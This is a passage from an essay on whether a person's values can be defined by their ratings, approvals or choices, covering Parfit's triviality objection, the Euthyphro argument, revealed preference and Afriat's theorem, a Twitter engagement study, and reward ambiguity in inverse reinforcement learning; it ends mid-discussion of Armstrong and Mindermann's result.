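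The announcement misleads only because readers take "aligned" in its ordinary sense. Muehlhauser finds a similar slip in the theologian William Lane Craig's argument that only a morality based on God can be objective. In one of Craig's senses, "objective" means independent of human opinion. Muehlhauser replies that a moral code based on the preferences of Washoe, a chimpanzee, would be objective in that sense too. To avoid the slip, the company has to define alignment independently of the training score and then treat the score as a measure of it. Even a crude independent check, such as asking users a month later whether the assistant had helped them, could then show that "training made it more aligned" is false.

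### Can one simply fix a meaning?

Muehlhauser nevertheless defends stipulation as a way to get past disputes about words, such as whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's brain, and nobody has to decide which meaning is correct.

Muehlhauser would treat moral words the same way. If someone asks whether capitalism is the best economic system, he first asks what she means by "best". Suppose she answers, roughly as Railton does, that the best system is the one a rational and fully informed agent would approve of if it counted everybody's interests equally. The question is now about facts, and Muehlhauser thinks the evidence suggests that such an agent would not approve of capitalism. Moore would ask whether what this agent approves of is really good. Muehlhauser replies that he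 has just explained how he is using the word, and adds, "I'm here to get something done".

Will Sawin, another contributor to LessWrong, argued in 2011 that "ought" statements cannot be reduced by definition to statements about the physical world. In Muehlhauser's summary, reasoning with "ought" relates normative ideas to one another and does not refer to physical things. If Sawin is right, anyone who defines what we ought to do as what people approve of has taken a moral position and needs to argue for it.

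A third participant doubted that moral disputes resemble the one about sound. People stop arguing about sound once they see that the word has two senses, but someone who believes that right and wrong depend on God's commands will keep arguing with an egoist who explains that by "right" he means "in my interest". The participant thought the dispute about fire was a better comparison. Some chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and others believed that they combine with oxygen. Both groups were disagreeing about the same fire, so the first group could not have settled the dispute by saying that by "fire" they meant the release of phlogiston.

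Muehlhauser concedes much of this. He suspects that a stipulated meaning for "ought" never matches what the speaker intended, and calls any such meaning a "fake utility function". He fixes a meaning this way only for people who can say what they mean. For others, he proposes studying the mental processes that produce the question, because we often don't know what we want and are unlikely to get it if someone rebuilds the world to fit our best guess. Given this concession, stipulation is a good way to make a question answerable but a poor way to find out what people value. Sawin's claim is harder to assess, but even if it is true of "ought", it does not apply to "what she values", which describes a person.

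### Parfit's triviality objection

Derek Parfit turned a kind of substitution into an argument against *naturalists*, who hold that facts about what we ought to do, or have reason to do, are natural facts, such as facts about desire or happiness. He published this *triviality objection* in 1997. Tanyi illustrates it with Joe, who wants to climb Mount Everest. Suppose that "I have a reason to do it" means "doing it would help satisfy a desire I now have". Then the argument is:

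1. Joe reasons, "Climbing Everest would satisfy a desire of mine, so I have a reason to climb it."
2. Given the definition, his conclusion means the same as his premise.
3. So he has learned only that what satisfies his desire satisfies his desire.
4. But someone who works out what she has reason to do reaches a conclusion that goes beyond the facts she started with.
5. So the definition leaves out what makes this a conclusion about what to do.

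The fourth step is the one a naturalist will resist. She can accept that Joe's conclusion is trivial. Tanyi thinks she has to justify this, because people who deliberate feel that they arrive at something new, but he admits that he does not know how to prove the point.

She might also drop the claim about meaning and say that the two *properties* are identical, as being water and being H2O are. Parfit thinks that his objection still applies. He accepts that some identities are informative. Our concept of heat is the concept of whatever melts solids, turns liquids into gases and causes certain sensations. When we learn that heat is molecular kinetic energy, we therefore learn that molecular kinetic energy has these *other* properties. So he asks what other property a utilitarian gives to acts that maximise happiness when she calls them right. *Parfit's Triviality Objection* (2009), a blog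 post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, discusses this version, which goes roughly as follows:

1. "Acts that maximise happiness are right" is a substantive normative claim.
2. A substantive normative claim about acts of some kind has to give them a normative property *different* from the one that picks them out.
3. If being right and maximising happiness are the same property, this claim gives those acts no different property.
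4. So they are not the same property.

Parfit imagines a utilitarian who tells a hospital's ethics committee that she ought to secretly kill a patient and use his organs to save several others. When the committee is horrified, she explains that she meant only that the killing would maximise happiness. She says there is no further property of being what she ought to do, so nobody has any reason to reject her claim. This is a terrible defence, but Chappell points out that naturalists don't usually understand their own moral claims in this deflated way.

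The usual reply is that moral identities are informative for the same reason as the identity about heat. In *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a review of a 2017 book of essays on Parfit, Sepielli reports that Railton compares some concepts to job descriptions. The job of "most reason to do" includes a special role in deliberation and a fit with certain clear cases. A naturalist who says that some natural property is what we have most reason to pursue gives us new information, because she tells us that this property fills the job. Jackson gives a similar answer in terms of his rightness role.

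Chappell at first thought that this reply succeeded, but later said he had been too quick. The fact that a property fills the role of "right" looks like a fact about our language or society, whereas Parfit's second premise requires a further *normative* property. A reader of the post suggested another difference from heat: we can understand melting without knowing anything about heat, but the ideas we connect with rightness, such as reasons and obligations, are themselves normative. If the description of the role mentions them, the naturalist has to reduce them as well. Jackson's side can only answer that a complete analysis would describe the role in non-normative terms, but nobody has produced such an analysis.

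Mark Schroeder tried to meet Parfit's demand directly. He argues that when we say someone has a reason, we imply that it is a fairly weighty one, and that being a weighty reason is a further normative property. But a speaker can cancel this implication by saying "You have a reason to do whatever satisfies a desire of yours, though it may be a very slight one", which still looks like a substantive normative claim. The reply therefore fails, though Schroeder has said that he did not intend it to be central to his case.

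Tanyi prefers an older idea of Railton's, that some reductions explain a thing away while others *vindicate* it by showing how it fits into the world. Chemists who worked out what happens in burning left no room for phlogiston, but the discovery that water is H2O explained why water exists and why it takes the form it does. Railton also mentions seaworthiness, which comes down to physical facts about a ship that sailors have every reason to care about. If a naturalist's account of reasons vindicates them in this way, it is not trivial, even though it adds no new property. Tanyi thinks that even a definition can do this if it brings out connections that were hard to see. If so, Parfit's objection does not refute such reductions in general, and critics have to examine each one separately.

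Defining a person's values as the ratings they have given does badly by this standard. We already know that people's values tend to outlast their moods, and that people appeal to their values when they take back a rating. A list of ratings explains neither fact. Anyone who accepted the list as a complete account would have reason to conclude that only ratings exist, and that talk of values behind them was a mistake, like talk of phlogiston.

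Sepielli reports that most contributors who discuss the triviality objection reject it, and he takes this to be the consensus among philosophers. He sees some merit in Parfit's position, because if a world without value would be as bleak as nihilists think, giving a new name to something already in it would not make it less bleak. This may explain why naturalism disappoints people, but it does not support the second premise, which no naturalist has a reason to grant.

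Even if the premise is true, it applies only to normative claims, so it does not count against a definition that merely describes what the viewer values.

### The Euthyphro question and missing explanations

A definition can also undermine an explanation. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines the pious as what all the gods love. Socrates asks him whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether things are pious because the gods love them. As Boise State University's *The Euthyphro Argument* explains, Euthyphro agrees that the gods love pious things because they are pious, and that a thing is god-loved because the gods love it, not the other way round. But if "pious" means "god-loved", his first answer becomes "the gods love god-loved things because they are god-loved", which contradicts his second. He has to give up one of the answers or the definition.

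Mark Johnston developed this into a general argument in the late 1980s and revised it in 1998. He aimed it at accounts on which a thing has some property if and only if it tends to produce a certain response in certain people under certain conditions. Miller, in *Euthyphro Dilemma*, gives Lewis's account of value as an example, and *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) outlines how the argument would apply both to Euthyphro's view of piety and to a modern view of value. For approval, the *missing-explanation argument* goes like this:

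1. "We tend to approve of kindness because it is good" can be a true explanation.
2. Suppose that "good" means "such that we tend to approve of it".
3. Then the explanation becomes "We tend to approve of kindness because we tend to approve of it".
4. That explains nothing, so "good" does not mean this.

The argument has to be about a general tendency, because a definition of this kind still allows some explanation of a single response. If the viewer gives a documentary a thumbs-up "because it's the sort of thing she approves of", we learn at least that she didn't do it by accident. Similarly, a glass may break because it is fragile, even if "fragile" means little more than "tends to break". But "because she tends to approve of documentaries" cannot explain why she tends to approve of them.

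López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, gives the main reply on behalf of a view like Lewis's. He accepts that, on such a view, we cannot explain why we approve of something by saying that it is good, but he denies that this was ever an explanation. Perhaps some things tend to amuse us because they lead us to expect a connection between ideas that we know are not connected. "Because they are funny" adds nothing to that causal story. Similarly, a full account of why we approve of kindness would mention what kind people do and how human minds work, without needing to add that kindness is good. López de Sa admits that this argument is not conclusive, since it relies on intuitions that his opponents may not share.

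The reply is strong because the first premise presupposes one side of the dispute. Miller reports Johnston's distinction between two readings of "a thing is good if and only if we tend to approve of it". On the *detectivist* reading, we approve of things because they are good. On the *projectivist* reading, they are good because we approve of them. Most people who offer such definitions intend the projectivist reading, so they would not accept the first premise.

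People who define value by approval have to say why we approve of some things and not others. Miller describes the corresponding problem for people who base morality on God's commands. If God commands things for no reason, morality is arbitrary. If God has reasons, for instance that an act is loving, then those reasons, rather than the command, seem to make the act right. Believers can answer that reasons often conflict and that a command settles the conflict. Someone who defines value by approval can say the same about approval. This is fairly plausible when a person has to choose between two good careers, but much less so for kindness, where the reasons all seem to exist before anyone approves.

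Orsi and Garcia (2021), in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*, give a related argument that does not depend on meanings, so it also applies to claims that two properties are identical. They criticise the view that to be good is to be a fitting object of a positive attitude. If two properties are the same, they argue, any fact that explains why a thing has one must explain why it has the other. Admiration fits a great painting partly because of what admiration is like, such as admirers' tendency to protect what they admire. But the painting's originality and beauty can make it good without facts about admiration being part of the explanation. Applied to approval, the argument is that human psychology helps to explain why we approve of kindness but need not help to explain why kindness is good. A projectivist will reply that it must help to explain both, so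 this argument is not a refutation either.

The missing explanation is a more serious problem when the definition is of what a particular person values. "She gave the documentary five stars because she values learning" is an ordinary psychological explanation. López de Sa's reply does not help here, because valuing is a state of mind, and states of mind cause people to give ratings. If her values are defined as the ratings she has given, they cannot explain those ratings. The definition also removes the difference between a rating that reflects what she cares about and one she gave to please a friend. This is a good reason to reject it before anyone builds a system on it. Defining her values as what she tends to approve of is better, because a tendency can explain a single rating, but it leaves the tendency unexplained.

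Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, proposes a solution that resembles the move from behaviourism to functionalism in theories of mind. Behaviourists identified pain with a tendency to groan and flinch. Functionalists identified it with whatever inner state plays a certain role, which includes causing the groaning and flinching. Such a state can explain the behaviour, whereas a tendency could not. Bradley (2012), in *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, argues that defining a state partly by its effects does not make explanations that cite it seriously empty. If we apply this to the viewer, valuing something is whatever state of mind normally produces her approval of it. Her values can then explain her approval, but her approval is now only evidence of them. A developer who accepts this definition can no longer read her values straight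 off her ratings, because someone has to find out what the underlying state is and whether it produced a given rating.

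## Values defined by choices

In the 1938 paper that introduced revealed preference, Samuelson complained that even the most modern work on demand showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to derive the theory of demand from purchases alone. Economists therefore often remember the young Samuelson as a committed behaviourist. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, disagrees, because from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson favoured an approach that keeps utility numbers but uses only their order. Later economists worked out exactly what revealed preference requires of a person's choices.

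### The axioms and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper buys one bundle of goods, x, when she could have afforded a different bundle, y. By the definition, she has revealed that she prefers x to y. Under Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference*, she never reveals the opposite, so if she buys y on another day, x must be too expensive for her that day. In symbols, if she buys x at prices p and y at prices q, and p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y, where p·x is the cost of x at prices p.

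This rule is easy to break. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and a shopper buys one loaf and two cheeses for 5, although two loaves and one cheese would have cost only 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two loaves and one cheese for 5, although one loaf and two cheeses would have cost only 4.

If she always likes having more, no utility function fits these purchases. On Monday she bought (1, 2) when she could have bought (3, 1), which is better than (2, 1), so (1, 2) must have more utility than (2, 1). On Tuesday she bought (2, 1) when she could have bought (1, 3), which is better than (1, 2), so (2, 1) must have more utility than (1, 2).

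The weak axiom compares bundles only two at a time, so it misses longer circles. Here a shopper makes three trips to buy three goods:

| Trip | Prices | She buys | Cost | Could have afforded | Could not afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 2) | A = (2, 1, 0) | 5 | B, for 4 | C, for 6 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 1) | B = (0, 2, 1) | 5 | C, for 4 | A, for 6 |
| 3 | (1, 2, 2) | C = (1, 0, 2) | 5 | A, for 4 | B, for 6 |

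She picks A over B on the first trip, and when she buys B on the second trip, she can't afford A. The same holds for the other pairs, so she satisfies the weak axiom. But she has revealed a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no ranking is consistent with all three.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out circles of any length in which at least one step is strict, meaning that the bundle she turned down was cheaper than the one she bought. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases could have come from someone maximising a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if the record satisfies this axiom. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that grew out of his theorem.

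The theorem comes with a recipe for the function. Let the shopper buy bundle xᵢ at prices pᵢ on trip i. If her purchases satisfy the axiom, one can find a number uᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ for each trip so that, for every pair of trips i and j,

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the values uᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ). If she could have afforded x on trip i, then pᵢ·x − pᵢ·xᵢ is zero or negative, so the utility of x is at most uᵢ, the utility of what she bought. For the shopper with the loaves and cheeses, the inequalities would require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. The recipe fails because u₁ and u₂ would each have to be smaller than the other.

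Most choices do not involve prices. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the corresponding condition for a person who picks one item from each menu. If she picks X from a menu, she must also pick X from any smaller menu that contains it. Her choices from all possible menus fit a ranking exactly when she meets this condition.

### Consistency without values

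By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits a person's purchases if they are consistent with one another, but that function may not describe anything she cares about.

Suppose the late-night viewer always picks the video whose title comes first alphabetically. Her choices are consistent, so a utility function fits them perfectly, but it only ranks the titles in alphabetical order. Rubinstein and Salant give a similar case, in which someone chooses between two job candidates whose files are stacked alphabetically. He ignores what is in the files and picks the candidate whose file is on top. An observer would wrongly conclude that he thinks that candidate is better.

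They also imagine a person who knows what she desires and systematically does the opposite, perhaps because of some mental problem. Her choices are as consistent as anyone's, but they reveal the reverse of her real ranking. A strict defender of revealed preference could deny that such a person is possible, because nobody desires what she always avoids. This reply is harder to make about choices that follow alphabetical order, since people who tick the first box on a form do not usually think they have expressed a preference for first boxes.

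Some records of purchases cannot fail the test. If prices never change, a shopper can reveal a preference for one bundle over another only when the first costs at least as much as the second, so her revealed preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. Even someone who chose at random would pass. An economist who reports that a household's purchases satisfy the generalised axiom therefore has to say how easily they could have violated it.

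Choices also don't reveal how people rank outcomes they cannot choose between. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game in which two players each pick *a* or *b*. Both players like matching on *a* best, matching on *b* second, and a mismatch least. The first player therefore picks whatever she expects the other to pick. Her choices show that she wants to match, but not that she prefers matching on *a*, because she doesn't control what the other player does. Many things people value, such as peace or a friend's recovery, are also outside their control.

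### The polite guest

A person can also have clear values and make choices that no ranking fits. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a host passes round a fruit bowl with one apple left. A guest would like the apple but doesn't want to take the last one, so he takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one.

A guest who can choose one of two apples or nothing picks an apple. When the host removes the other apple, he picks nothing, although the apple he wanted is still there. This breaks the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice, so no ranking of these options fits what he does. His choices still make sense, because he wants an apple but also wants to be polite, which means not taking the last one.

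We can make his choices consistent again by describing his options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" is a different act from "taking one of two apples". Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* explains why this helps less than it seems to. Suppose you take an apple rather than a banana. You may like apples more, or you may want to leave the banana for someone else. You may prefer whatever is on the left, or have a preference about what to take on a Monday afternoon in Paris. If we include everything that might matter in the description, no option ever appears on two menus. Then no set of choices could violate the axioms, and we couldn't use one choice to predict the next.

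Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care only about the goods they end up with. Schwarz objects that real people care about more than that, so the resulting utility functions misrepresent their values. He knows of no good solution.

This is a more serious problem for a definition of values than an occasional wrong result. We treat "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two" as different choices because we know that people care about manners, and we ignore the day of the week because we assume they don't care about it. Somebody has to make these decisions before applying the definition, and that requires judging what the guest values, which is what the definition was supposed to determine.

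### What the chooser believes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Schwarz illustrates this with a case in which you like apples more than bananas but take the banana because you wrongly believe that the apple is made of wax. Anyone who infers your preference from your choice gets it backwards. To get it right, they would have to know what you believed, but revealed preference was meant to avoid relying on mental states such as beliefs.

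Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) replies that the objection requires only a "limited mentalism". Economists have to take account of a person's beliefs when listing her options, but they can still treat her preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice. On this view, you chose between a piece of wax and a banana, not between an apple and a banana, so it is no surprise that you took the banana.

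Schwarz doubts that this is enough. Suppose you know that one of two cups holds water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which, and you take the petrol. Describing your options as "water" and "petrol" seems to agree with your beliefs, yet you don't prefer petrol. He also asks what to do about someone who only suspects that the apple is wax, since her choice will depend on how strongly she suspects it and how much she would mind.

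If a person suspects that the fruit is wax, decision theory treats taking it as a gamble that yields an apple if the fruit is real and wax if it isn't, and represents her uncertainty by probabilities. But we still have to work out which gamble she is taking. Schwarz thinks we can do that only by describing her act in a suitable way, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple". So Thoma is probably right that the theory can still work if it uses some information about people's mental states, but we can no longer apply it just by watching them.

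### Which choices are mistakes?

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin ask whether enough data on a person's choices could show which choices are mistakes. Their main example is betting on a fair coin.

The bet (120, 90) pays $120 if the next coin flip is heads and $90 if it is tails. After seeing three heads in a row, a woman picks (85, 120) over (120, 90), giving up $2.50 on average to win more if tails comes up. After three tails, she picks (120, 85) over (90, 120), again giving up $2.50 on average, this time to win more if heads comes up. When she has seen no flips, she picks the bet with the higher average from each pair.

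Her choices fit two explanations equally well. She may be committing the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due". Or she may know that the odds are even and simply enjoy betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails, in which case she makes no mistake. Both explanations predict the same bets, so watching more bets of this kind won't tell us which is true. The first seems obvious, and we reject the second because we assume that people don't care about coin flips for their own sake. That assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from her choices.

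A more extreme example in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), by the same two economists, shows how much work such assumptions do. Let u(cake | {cake, death}) be the utility of getting cake when the menu offers cake and a painful death. Suppose a person's utilities are:

u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death})

u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake})

Suppose someone always picks cake over death when she has a choice, but would most like somebody to impose death on her without giving her a choice. We can't rule this out by letting her choose between the one-item menus {cake} and {death}, because both cake and death are available to her during that choice. We reject this possibility by common sense, but no record of her choices could refute it.

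Temptation is a more realistic case. Kőszegi and Rabin describe somebody who would be happiest if the only snack were an apple, but who eats candy when it is available because resisting it is unpleasant. She might never get rid of the candy either, since that would mean admitting she is weak. The late-night viewer may be in the same position, even though she keeps the app on her phone. General theorems about learning from behaviour establish the same point for agents who may be irrational.

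Kőszegi and Rabin still treat choices as evidence of what people want. Once we accept that the woman commits the gambler's fallacy, we can learn her preferences from other bets that would otherwise be baffling. Suppose that after three heads she takes a bet that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails, and turns down one that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. After three tails, she takes four oranges for heads and four apples for tails over five apples for heads and five oranges for tails. Each time she gives up a fruit to put the oranges on the side she thinks is due, so she must like oranges more than apples. Her choices reveal this preference even though they don't serve it, since she gets less fruit and is no more likely to get oranges.

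This is a good argument for using choices as evidence of preferences, but it counts against defining preferences as choices. If her preferences were simply her choices, she could never choose badly by her own standards.

### Ranking only where choices never conflict

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious choice-based approach. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes it as having two steps.

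The first is to discard choices that are clearly mistakes. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth may avoid mince pie because she doesn't know it contains fruit and no meat. In a later version, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person based it on an understanding of the options that conflicts with the information she has, and would otherwise have chosen differently.

The remaining choices then give a ranking. One option is *unambiguously* better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If she never takes liquorice when there is another snack, however the cafeteria arranges them, every other snack ranks above liquorice. But if she takes whichever of chocolate and a banana is at eye level, neither ranks above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel do not try to settle which she really prefers.

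This ranking has no cycles as long as a person picks something from every menu. Suppose A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If she were offered all three, A would rule out B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A, so she could pick nothing. The method therefore gives a consistent ranking even for people whose choices violate the usual axioms.

By construction, the definition leaves some pairs of options unranked, so it is incomplete in the literal sense. More data can only add gaps, because later observations never remove a conflict between earlier choices. Someone who watches the cafeteria for a year, through hungry days and rearranged shelves, may end up with almost no ranking. The only way to fill the gaps is to discard some choices as mistakes, which requires evidence about what the person believed.

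Thoma gives two reasons why there might be a gap. One is that the person's desires may be too imprecise to rank the snacks. The person wants snacks that are healthy, tasty and cheap, but there may be no fact about how much taste is worth how much money. In that case, the definition is right to leave the snacks unranked. The other is that the person may have made a mistake that nobody can prove. Then the person does value one snack more, and the definition misses it. Thoma thinks an economist who wants to avoid paternalism should accept this, because it is better to leave a question open than to overrule someone on weak evidence. That is sensible for an economist, but it means that the ranking and the person's values can differ.

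The same cautious rule can still give wrong verdicts. Rubinstein and Salant describe a woman who always does the opposite of what she desires. Her choices never contradict each other, and she need not be misinformed about her options, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would keep all her choices and rank her options in the reverse of the order she desires. The rule would also conclude that a viewer who picks another clip over sleep every night unambiguously prefers clips.

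The economist Robert Sugden would give up ranking options. As Thoma reports, he counts people as better off whenever they gain options without losing any. This avoids guessing what anyone really prefers, but it is also incomplete because it cannot compare two sets of options when each contains something the other lacks. It also implies that adding candy to someone's options helps them even if they would be happier without the temptation.

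### Revealed preference as a tool

Revealed preference still has defenders despite the many objections to it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds this surprising, but notes that several philosophers, including Thoma, have recently offered new arguments for the theory. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma observes that most philosophers who work on decision theory instead take preferences to be mental states that cannot be reduced to choices, although the behavioural interpretation is still common in economics.

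In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma gives a practical reason for the behavioural interpretation. An economist who wants to predict what people buy needs preferences that are stable and consistent, and may have to describe the options in great detail to get them. People may have no attitudes towards options described in such detail. A shopper may never have compared two whole baskets of groceries, though she has views about price and taste. Thoma therefore recommends that economists first ascribe whatever preferences fit the choices they are studying, and only then ask which mental states explain the pattern. She expects that attitudes to particular features of the options will explain it more often than an overall ranking will.

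This is a good defence of a modelling tool. An economist can use it to forecast demand for coffee without knowing why anyone drinks it. But the defence doesn't support defining values as revealed preferences, and Thoma doesn't propose that definition. If the pattern in a person's choices needs an explanation, the pattern is not itself that explanation. In her 2021 paper, she says that people's interests consist in more basic desires about features such as health, taste and cost. Choices are a fallible guide to how well an option serves those desires.

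Gabriel also objects that an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can choose wrongly. A defender can accept this, since the definition is only meant to describe what a person values. The harder objections, such as the guest's manners, the wax apple and the gambler's bets, concern the person's own point of view.

### Twitter users' choices and wishes

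Companies that rank content by engagement treat a click or a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and published the study in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

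In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid each person's Twitter page while collecting the first ten tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets of tweets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

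Users rated the tweets that Twitter had picked slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, and psychologists usually call even 0.2 a small effect. Users rated the political tweets that Twitter had picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The picked political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, the ranking favoured ones hostile to the other political side, and users felt worse about that side after reading what it had picked.

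Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking than with the chronological one. If we judge by time spent, then, users prefer the engagement-based ranking. But when researchers ask them about individual tweets, they only slightly prefer it overall and dislike the political tweets it selects. The two measures conflict, though less broadly than critics of social media sometimes suggest.

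An economist could fairly object that engagement is not revealed preference in the strict sense. Twitter's ranking drew on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Someone who writes a furious reply to a tweet hasn't chosen it over another. Twitter did let users switch from the ranked feed to the chronological one, and that choice is closer to what Samuelson had in mind. But a person may stay with a feed because she likes it, because she has never thought about the setting, or because she can't resist it, the problem Kőszegi and Rabin describe.

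The study's sample and design also limit what it can show. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated around twenty tweets in a row, which may have tired them. The researchers collected each person's feeds only once. The two feeds were not fully independent, because people tend to follow accounts that Twitter's ranking has already shown them.

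Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the feed Twitter had picked, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same. The researchers warn that ranking by what people say they want could show people more of what they already believe, though the researchers had only those twenty or so tweets per person to choose from.

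## Why behaviour alone cannot identify values

More bets of the same kind would not show whether Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler was making a mistake. AI researchers face a general version of this problem. They want machines to learn what people value by watching them, often over long sequences of actions, each of which changes what the person can do next.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given *policy* (a rule for what to do in every situation) the best one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists two reasons for Ng and Russell's interest. They wanted to model how people and animals learn,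 and to give machines a reward function to work with. A reward function is often much shorter to state than a policy copied from a person, and it can guide a machine in situations where the machine has nobody to copy.

Ng and Russell also noticed that if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the one the machine has observed. This reward is therefore always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. To exclude it, Ng and Russell chose a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a clear margin. But the margin is only a rule for picking an answer, because nothing in a person's behaviour shows that her values are the ones that make her alternatives look worst.

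### Potential shaping

Many less trivial reward functions also lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the late-night viewer can go straight to sleep, which is worth 5 to her, or watch a documentary first. Starting the documentary is worth 2, and falling asleep after it is worth 4. She *discounts* later rewards by a factor γ = 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths as much. The documentary plan is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so she watches it.

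Now give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called *potential shaping*. If the potential is 10 while she is watching the documentary and 0 otherwise, the rewards become:

| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight to sleep | 5 | 5 |
| Starting the documentary | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |
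| Falling asleep after it | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Whole documentary plan | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 | 11 − 0.9 × 6 = 5.6 |

Both plans are worth what they were before. When she leaves a state, shaping takes away whatever it added when she entered, so plans that start in the same place all change by the same amount. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment.

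More data cannot remove this ambiguity. A standard model treats people as noisily optimal, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always. For this model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch described every reward function that fits a given policy in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result for a fixed number of steps. If π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, then, leaving out the time index,

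r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)],

where E[ν(s′)] is the average of ν over the states that may come next. The function ν can assign any numbers to the states before the end, and each choice gives exactly one reward function that fits. Recent work has extended the result. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a proof for much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones, where rewards can also differ on events that never occur.

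A machine that only has to choose well for the viewer can use either R or R′. But they describe her very differently. Under R she enjoys both the documentary and going to sleep afterwards, while under R′ she loves starting it and hates the end. Someone defining what she values therefore has to decide which description is right, even though an engineer building the machine does not.

### When the ambiguity does harm

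Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ambiguities matter for which uses. They compared the reward functions that fit a source of data equally well with those that would give the same result in a particular application. If every reward function that fits the data gives the same result, the ambiguity is harmless. It is usually harmless for a machine that will act in the environment where it learned.

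In a different environment it may not be. Suppose the viewer's app has a "surprise me" button that plays a documentary or a clip with equal probability, and closing the app is worth 3 to her. Three viewers might have these rewards:

| | Documentary | Clip | Value of the button now | Value if it plays a documentary 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Beth | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7.2 |
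| Cara | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |

All three press the button, and a machine that watches them learns only that the button's average value to each of them is more than 3. If the company then changes the button to play a documentary nine times out of ten, Cara would be better off closing the app. A machine that assumed she had Beth's values would keep pressing the button for her.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. They prove that noisily optimal behaviour in one environment determines the reward function only up to redistribution and potential shaping. They also prove that if actions lead to different results in a new environment, the learned reward for those actions can have any average value. This second result assumes that reward depends on what happens after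 an action and not only on the action itself. The assumption is natural for values, since people usually press buttons for the sake of what comes next.

### A reward and a planner

Everything so far assumes that people pursue their rewards fairly well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into actions and contains all her skill, laziness and bias. Nobody can observe R or p directly. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is her policy.

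"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Even then, its first theorem says that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) produces π when given R. One such planner ignores the reward it is given and always produces π.

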